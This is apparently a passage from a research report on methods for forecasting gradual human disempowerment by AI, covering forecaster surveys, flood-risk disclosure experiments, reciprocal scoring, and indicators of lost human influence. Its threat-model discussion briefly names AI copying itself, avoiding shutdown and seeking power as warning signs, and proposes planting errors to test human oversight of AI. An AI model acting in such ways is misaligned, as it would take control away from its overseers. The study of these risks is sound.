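The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
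| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

These sceptics had paid attention to the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and they could summarize the other side's arguments well. They expected very capable AI almost as confidently as the worried group did, but they doubted that it would transform the world quickly.

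The last question in the table, about when AI will become the main force in the world, is the closest to disempowerment, although this could happen with people's approval. The sceptics also expected it to happen, but about four centuries later. The Forecasting Research Institute says the long gap between the sceptics' dates for powerful AI and for AI's dominance still needs explaining. It also found that the sceptics were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption led superforecasters to badly misjudge AI's abilities, but forecasters who expected little effect on employment by late 2026 were right.

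Two other findings are evidence that superforecasters did not neglect the risk from AI. When Hadshar's team asked them to assume that AI able to replace all human labour would arrive by 2070, their median forecast of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to only 1%. So their low forecasts reflected doubt about what such AI would do, as well as about when it would arrive. They also gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks in the tournament, so they thought the danger deserved more attention even though they considered it unlikely.

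Investors and officials, who haven't spent 80 hours on the subject, may still neglect the risk. These studies also asked mostly about extinction and other catastrophes, so a forecaster could have good reasons to think AI won't kill everyone without ever having considered whether it might leave people powerless.

Researchers could learn more by asking experts for three numbers instead of one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests asking how certain they are that an event will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know, with the three answers adding up to 100%. The two forecasters below would both give a probability of 1%, because each has 99 times as much evidence against the event as for it.

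| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Forecaster B | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% |

Forecaster A doubts the risk, while Forecaster B has hardly any evidence either way. B may have studied the question carefully and found little evidence, so researchers would also need to ask how much time each forecaster spent on it.

Researchers could also run an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the forecasters read a careful account of how AI disempowerment might happen and the objections to that account. If forecasters had been neglecting the risk, those who read the account should give different forecasts from those who didn't. But a detailed description can raise a forecast just by making the outcome easier to imagine, as may have happened in AI Impacts' survey. The experiment would therefore also need an equally detailed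 account of a danger known to be tiny, to measure how much detail alone raises forecasts.

Sceptics with justified doubts should also change their forecasts in response to evidence. Some teams in the 2022 tournament argued that people won't put AI in charge of critical systems because that would be too risky, while others argued that they will because it is so efficient. A sceptic who relies on the first argument can say in advance which handovers of control would change their forecast and by how much. If those handovers happen and the forecast stays the same, the doubt didn't depend on that argument. The sceptics in the 2023 exercise named evidence that would change their forecasts of extinction, including proof that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Near-term economic effects would have changed their minds very little, so a test for gradual disempowerment would need its own list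 of evidence.

### Short horizons as part of the mechanism

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo argues that neglect is one of the causes of AI disempowerment, as well as a mistake people make about the risk. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select news for its emotional pull make governments concentrate on visible crises. Each crisis takes money and analysts away from long-term work, until the people who could have foreseen the next problem have left. Meanwhile, governments build the values of the time into their AI systems, and eventually nobody has the skill or standing to change them.

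In Sahoo's simulation, people's ability to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a formal way to contest AI's decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These results depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, as a simple example shows. Suppose a ministry has 100 people who can check AI's decisions, loses 10% of them every year, and can't recover once fewer than 30 are left. It passes that point after 12 years. If it halves the loss rate to 5%, it passes that point after 24 years. But if it still loses 10% a year and also hires five new people annually, the number levels off at 50 and never falls below 30. Whether safeguards only delay the outcome therefore depends on whether institutions can rebuild their expertise, and Sahoo offers no data on that.

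The first step of the argument is more plausible, since officials already tend to neglect slow hazards. But governments sometimes plan far ahead. Britain, for example, projects life expectancy decades into the future to estimate the cost of pensions.

If Sahoo is right, low forecasts could help cause disempowerment by discouraging prevention. High forecasts could help prevent it if they provoke the resistance Jedlička expects. Jedlička compares such effects to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

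A forecast of disempowerment might change the risk by changing what governments do, whereas a flood forecast doesn't change how much it rains. Suppose governments ignore a forecast of 5%, and the true risk becomes 15%. If the forecast is 20%, they act, and the risk falls to 5%, so both forecasts are wrong. If the risk falls linearly between these two forecasts, only a forecast of 11% matches the risk it produces. A forecaster who wants to be accurate should say 11%, but one who wants to prevent the harm has a reason to say 20%.

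## Which corrections have been tested, and what they achieved

A method that raises people's estimates of a slow risk improves them only if they were too low. The best tests therefore check whether a method makes forecasts more accurate. Other tests record what people do, such as which houses they make offers on. The weakest tests measure only how worried people say they are, which can't show whether the worry is justified.

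### Doubling times and statistical trends

Rewording a growth rate can make people's answers more accurate. Schonger and Sele told some of their Swiss students how often the number of infections doubled, instead of how much it grew each day. Growth of 26% a day means doubling about every three days, so thirty days of growth is ten doublings, which is easier to picture. These students still tended to guess too low, but their errors were smaller. Students did best when the question asked how much time slower growth would gain, and the median student got this right. At 9% a day, infections double about every eight days, so ten doublings take 80 days instead of 30, a gain of 50 days.

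The students knew the growth rate, but forecasters usually have to estimate it. Statistical models can help if there is a long record of data. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared models of energy technology costs with experts' forecasts. In some of the models, costs fall by the same percentage every year. Others used Wright's law, under which costs fall by the same percentage each time total production doubles.

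Meng and colleagues ran the models using only data available at various past dates, then compared the models' and experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. For the six technologies they could check, the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology.

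Cost forecasts based on Wright's law can be too cautious because they depend on a forecast of production. Suppose solar panels cost $4 a watt and get 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. They cost $2.56 after two doublings and $1.31 after five. An analyst who knows the 20% figure but expects production to grow as slowly as the International Energy Agency predicted will still expect panels to stay expensive.

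Trend extrapolation also beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, which is good evidence for starting from a simple trend. But extrapolating a trend requires a long series of measurements in the same unit, such as dollars per watt. Forecasters have such a series for labour's share of output but not for human influence as a whole.

### Detecting political decay from headlines

Researchers often date a democratic decline years after it began, as V-Dem did with Cambodia. Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Similarity Measures in Newspaper Text*, tried to shorten the delay using news from more than 170 countries. Their software represents each headline's meaning as a list of numbers, then measures how close it is to examples describing a coup, a leader evading a term limit or an attack on the courts. A model combines the results for each country and month to flag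 likely events, which people then check.

The researchers trained the detection model on data for 1989–2014 and tested it on data up to October 2025. Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* reports that the model outperformed searches for fixed keywords. It was especially useful for detecting attacks on courts, which journalists describe in many different ways.

A second model uses news, past events, and political and economic data to forecast whether an event will happen in the next 12 months. *Forecasting and Nowcasting with Text as Data* (Vassallo, 2026) gives the model's results for January 2010 to March 2025, with each forecast based only on earlier data.

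| Event | Ranking score | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Evasion of a term limit | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Weakening of the judiciary | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The ranking score is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which an event followed than to one in which none did. A coin flip would score 0.5. Average precision is roughly the share of warnings that come true, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for issuing one. If a list of 50 warnings about courts had a precision of 22%, 11 would be right and 39 would be false alarms. (Precision tends to be higher for more common events, so the table doesn't show that attacks on courts are easier to predict than coups.)

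An analyst can therefore use the model to choose which countries to look at more closely, but a warning alone is weak evidence that a country's courts are about to lose their independence. Vassallo calls the task very difficult and expects people to remain important in coding the events.

This is still better evidence than most corrections have, because the researchers scored the forecasts against more than a decade of later events. But each forecast covers only one year. In Hungary, such a system might have flagged the early retirement of judges without indicating how long the damage would last. The system also relies on journalists being able to report events.

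### Training forecasters and combining their answers

Less than an hour of training can make forecasters more accurate. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a short course in a four-year forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies. The course taught people to use base rates, among other techniques. Those who took it had Brier scores, a measure of forecasting error, 6–11% lower than those who didn't.

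Most of the questions resolved within a year. The training might help as much with questions about 2050, since base rates matter there too, but no one has followed trained and untrained forecasters long enough to find out.

Combining forecasts also helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median did much better than individuals. Researchers have sometimes improved a crowd's forecast further by pushing it towards 0% or 100%. One way is to square the odds, so that a forecast of 70%, or 7 to 3, becomes 49 to 9, or 84%. The reason for doing this is that if several people each have different evidence that an event is likely, together they should be more confident than any of them is alone.

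Making a combined forecast more extreme increases its error if the forecasters all make the same mistake. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and squaring the odds would have lowered that to 0.06%. Forecasters of AI disempowerment have read many of the same arguments and lack independent evidence, so there is little reason to make their combined forecast more extreme.

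### Stating a risk over a longer period

A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in thirty years, and people told the thirty-year figure don't have to work it out. In experiments by Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), people who saw the risk over a longer period perceived more danger than those who saw the yearly figure.

How a risk is worded can also change decisions. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) ran six experiments in which people's choices about protecting themselves from rare losses affected their pay. Participants took more protective action when they saw the cumulative risk. The effect persisted when they chose repeatedly and saw the result each time. This is encouraging because years without a flood might otherwise lead people to ignore the warning.

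Chaudhry and colleagues also found that long periods made people less sensitive to the size of the probability. Very long periods make different risks look similar. Over 200 years, a house with a 2% yearly risk of flooding has a 98% chance of flooding at least once, and a house with a 1% yearly risk has an 87% chance. Thirty years is a sensible period for a house because it matches the length of a mortgage.

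### Flood scores on a property website

Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues (2024), in *Expecting Climate Change*, tested whether flood information affects people looking for a home. Their experiment began in late 2020 and covered 17.5 million users of the property website Redfin. A randomly chosen group saw each home's flood score, from 1 for minimal risk to 10 for extreme risk, and its chance of flooding over thirty years. Everyone else saw the same pages without this information. The scores came from First Street, then a non-profit.

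Among people who had been looking at high-risk homes, those who saw the flood scores were viewing homes with 12% less flood risk after two months. They made offers on homes with flood scores about 57% lower than those of the homes the control group chose. They didn't look for cheaper or smaller homes, but they accepted neighbourhoods that were less convenient for walking and cycling. People who had started with safer homes hardly changed their searches.

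Responses to the scores for individual houses were similar in Republican and Democratic counties and across income levels. In states with disclosure laws, by contrast, the discount for homes in flood zones was larger in counties where residents worried more about climate change. A score for a specific house may persuade people who would not be persuaded by a general warning about flood zones.

By chance, some homes had more viewers who could see the scores than others did. Fairweather and colleagues used these differences to estimate that a high-risk home would sell for $7,000 (1.7%) less if every Redfin user in the experiment who viewed it saw its score. These users made up only 8% of the housing market, so the researchers scaled up the effect to suggest that informing everyone might lower the price by about 21%, or $85,000.

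The larger figure, $85,000, is much less reliable. It assumes that each additional informed buyer lowers the price by the same amount, although the first few might be enough to set the price. Fairweather and colleagues note that it is similar to the average cost of flood damage, $66,000, but an owner bears that cost only if the house floods. At a 3% discount rate, thirty years of risk would justify an $85,000 reduction only if the chance of such a flood were about 6.6% every year. Some very exposed houses may face that much risk, but a house at the edge of the 100-year flood zone does not.

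The experiment is strong evidence that many buyers had lacked information about flood risk or hadn't thought about it. It can't show that prices became more accurate, because that also depends on whether First Street's scores were right. It also can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the thirty-year figure, because users saw both.

Labels can influence buyers even when the risk is nearly the same. First Street calls flood risk scores of 7 and 8 "severe" and scores of 9 and 10 "extreme". Billings, Calder-Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Price and Distributional Impact of Flood Risk Disclosure*, studied homes near the cutoff between these categories. Homes labelled "extreme" sold for 3.3% less, or about $13,000 on a $400,000 house, and stayed on the market a week longer.

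Buyers of the "extreme" homes also had 5.3% lower incomes. Billings and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lower prices, rather than to differences in how much richer and poorer buyers dislike flood risk. Better information can therefore shift a danger onto people less able to recover from it, even if it makes prices more accurate.

### How the scores lost support

Zillow, the largest US property website, began displaying First Street's climate risk scores in September 2024 and removed them about a year later. The removal affected more than a million listings, according to a New York Times report reproduced in SEJ's *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings*. Estate agents had complained that the scores hurt sales, and homeowners had found no way to challenge them. A Californian listing service that Zillow relies on for data questioned the scores' accuracy. Zillow replaced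 the scores with a link to First Street's website, according to RISMedia's *Zillow removes climate risk scores* (2025).

Buyers who already worry about flooding may follow the link, but those who have never thought about it probably won't, and they are the ones the scores were most likely to help. Redfin and two other competitors kept showing the scores after Zillow stopped, according to USC Dornsife.

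Nebraska sued First Street in August 2026. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* alleges that First Street's flood predictions are far higher than past insurance claims and other models suggest, and that they ignore steps owners have taken to protect their homes. Florida sued in October over what it calls flawed scores, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026). First Street's founder, Matthew Eby, says its data proved highly accurate in the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, but accuracy on fires wouldn't show that the flood scores are right.

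Fairweather and colleagues describe First Street's flood model as peer-reviewed and among the best available, but accept that it will overstate the risk in some places and understate it in others. The public scores don't include a margin of error. If the scores are generally too high, some buyers have been overpaying for safety. Gourevitch and colleagues' estimate of how much US homes are overvalued would also be too high, because they used the same model.

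Researchers can test flood-risk scores for houses without waiting thirty years, because there are so many houses. If 100,000 houses each have a 2% yearly chance of flooding, about 2,000 should flood in an average year. A fair test would still need several years and many different places, because a single flood hits many houses at once. A score for the risk that humanity will lose its influence could be checked against only one outcome, though separate countries and occupations could provide partial tests.

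### Graphs and stories that raise concern

A change can seem larger when a graph shows it as a series of yes-or-no events. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 799 people learned about an imaginary town with cold winters and a lake used for skating. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The underlying trend was equally strong in both graphs.

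People who saw the temperature graph rated the impact of climate change at 6.6 out of 10 on average, while those who saw the lake graph rated it at 7.5. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. A test with data from five real lakes gave a similar gap, 6.7 compared with 7.8.

Part of the effect came from people perceiving a sudden change that wasn't there. In another experiment with 398 people, the trends were steady, but 73% of those who saw a lake graph thought the pattern had a marked break, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. People who perceived a break also rated the impact higher. Liu and colleagues found that even a statistical model designed to detect breaks as well as possible tended to find false ones in the lake data.

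The lake graph can make a gradual change more noticeable, which might help with shifting baselines. But the experiment had no correct rating to compare with people's answers, so it can't show that a rating of 7.5 is more accurate than 6.6. A yes-or-no graph also omits information, since a winter just too warm for the lake to freeze looks the same as one ten degrees warmer.

Detailed scenarios can also mislead forecasters. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts to imagine specific futures for a country. As they divided the possibilities into finer scenarios, the probabilities they gave added up to more than 100%. Experts who were open to many points of view were especially prone to this error, perhaps because they could find something plausible in every story.

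Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that people will lose their influence to AI and a 90% chance that they will keep it. A researcher then asks about four separate routes to losing it, and the forecaster gives each one 5%. Losing influence now gets 20%, so if keeping it still gets 90%, the probabilities add up to 110%. To fix this, the forecaster has to consider the ways of keeping influence in as much detail and then make the total 100%. The right probability of losing influence might still be closer to 20%, because the forecaster may have overlooked one of the routes at first.

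### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that won't resolve in their lifetime. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed rewarding them for predicting what another group of good forecasters will say. Suppose two teams estimate the chance that most people will have lost their political influence by 2100. The teams can't communicate, and each member's reward depends on how close their estimate is to the other team's median. If both teams are competent, studying the evidence should be the best way to guess what the other will say. The organizers can pay everyone within a week.

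Karger and colleagues tested scoring people's forecasts against those of another group. These people were about as accurate as people scored against what happened. This is encouraging, but the test could only use questions that resolved soon enough to compare the two methods.

But reciprocal scoring discourages forecasters from using evidence that others lack. Suppose one forecaster finds good reasons to put the risk at 15% but expects the other team's median to be 3%. If the penalty is the squared difference and the other median is 3%, the forecaster is penalized 0.0144 for reporting 15% and nothing for reporting 3%. If both teams neglect the risk, each will score well by predicting the other's low median. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad might have scored almost perfectly under this rule if the other team's median had been similar.

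### Finding questions that resolve sooner

Another approach is to forecast earlier events that would help show how likely the distant one is. For its conditional trees project, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. It asked them which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then turned their answers into 75 questions.

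A useful question has an answer that is both uncertain and important. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%. One event has a 50% chance of happening, and would raise the forecast to 1.5% if it happened or lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. Either way, the forecast would move by half a percentage point. A second event would raise the forecast to 20%, but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The question of whether it will happen would move the forecast by about 0.004 points on average, so it is much less useful even though the event is more dramatic.

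The institute compared a selection of its questions with the AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two platforms. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, estimated how much the answers would change their minds. Among questions resolving by 2030, the institute's were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). The table gives some of the highest scores from each source, where 100% means as informative as learning whether AI causes extinction.

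| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Administrative disempowerment | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

The new questions are clearly better by this measure, but the popular ones scored poorly. Even the best new question would give these forecasters only a small part of the information they want. The scores also rely on eight people's guesses, some made very quickly, about how they would react when the questions resolve. Nobody can check these guesses until then, and they may be wrong, since people often find it hard to predict how their own views will change.

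It can also be unclear whether an event would raise or lower the risk. The experts in the institute's conditional trees project thought extinction more than twice as likely if administrative disempowerment happened by 2030 as if it didn't. The institute cautions that only four to six experts answered each of these questions. But disempowerment of this kind might also prompt governments to act and so make the world safer. In the institute's adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people worried about AI, the worried participants expected deadly warning events to lower the risk for that reason.

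During the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the other side's arguments weren't the reason for the change.

The near-term questions didn't explain much of the gap either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the best would close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the typical members of each group when it resolves in 2030, or about 5%. The groups also differed on which questions mattered most. The worried group cared more about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and evidence that AI was seeking power. An answer that persuades one group may therefore have little effect on the other.

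Whether their own peers would change their minds was a highly informative question for both groups. Relying on peers in this way is reasonable if they have studied evidence that the forecaster hasn't. But if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, a group can stay wrong for a long time.

The exercise improved understanding of the disagreement but didn't bring the groups' views closer together, and it can't yet show which group was right. Most of its questions resolve by 2030. If one group has forecast AI's abilities much better by then, its forecasts for 2100 will deserve somewhat more trust.

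### Indicators of lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, instead of waiting for a catastrophe. The first four indicators in the table are based on their suggestions, and the last follows from how AI could change a government's budget.

| Indicator | What a change could mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP rises | The economy needs people less | People may still own the AI and decide what it produces |
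| AI makes more major corporate decisions | Managers are losing control | Managers may still set the goals and reverse bad decisions |
| AI produces more popular content | Human taste matters less | Audiences may still choose what succeeds |
| Laws become more complex | Lawmakers need AI to understand them | Laws can become complex without AI |
| Wages provide less tax revenue | The state depends less on workers | The government may simply have cut income tax |

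All five can be measured at least roughly, but most track how much people use AI or depend on it. People's influence also depends on whether they could still refuse it. Officials who accept every recommendation from an AI system may have lost the ability to judge the recommendations, or the recommendations may be good.

A ministry could distinguish these cases by hiding known errors among the system's recommendations. Suppose it plants ten errors each year, and officials catch eight in 2027 but only two in 2032. If the errors were equally hard to spot, the officials have become worse at checking them. This test would measure one part of human control well, but not whether the ministry listens to its citizens.

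Combining indicators into one index introduces another problem, because the result depends partly on the formula chosen. Suppose a country scores 90 out of 100 for human influence over its economy, 90 for culture and 10 for the state. The ordinary average is 63. The geometric average, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, is 43. The ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, while the geometric average penalizes a weak area more heavily. If loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, even 43 could be too high.

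There are no past cases of AI disempowerment to test these indicators on, but researchers can test individual steps of the argument. For example, they could check whether workers in occupations that adopt AI early lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs. A few years of data from many occupations could show whether an indicator gives any warning.

### How ready the methods are

The table rates how ready each method is for use in forecasting AI disempowerment today. A method can be ready for one part of the problem even if nobody knows whether it improves forecasts of the final outcome.

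| Method | What tests have shown | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Training and taking the median | More accurate forecasts, mostly up to a year ahead | Usable now, but won't correct a mistake most forecasters share |
| Statistical trends | Better forecasts of technology costs | Usable now for wages, employment and AI revenue |
| Doubling times and longer periods | Better intuitive arithmetic, and more protective action | Usable once someone has a credible rate |
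| News-based warnings | Some ability to predict political disruption within a year | Needs examples of decisions moving from people to AI |
| Public risk scores | Large changes in home buyers' behaviour | Not ready, because nobody can check the score |
| Yes-or-no graphs | More concern, partly from an illusion | Unsuitable for improving probabilities |
| Detailed scenarios | Probabilities that add up to more than 100% | Usable only with equal detail on both sides |
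| Reciprocal scoring | Accuracy similar to ordinary scoring on questions that resolved | Usable for effort, but could reward shared neglect |
| Conditional trees | Questions that eight forecasters rated as more informative | Needs a final question about influence instead of extinction |
| Adversarial collaboration | A clearer account of why people disagree | Usable now to separate doubt from neglect |
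| Indicators of lost influence | No test yet of whether they give warning | Ready to collect, but not to turn into a probability |
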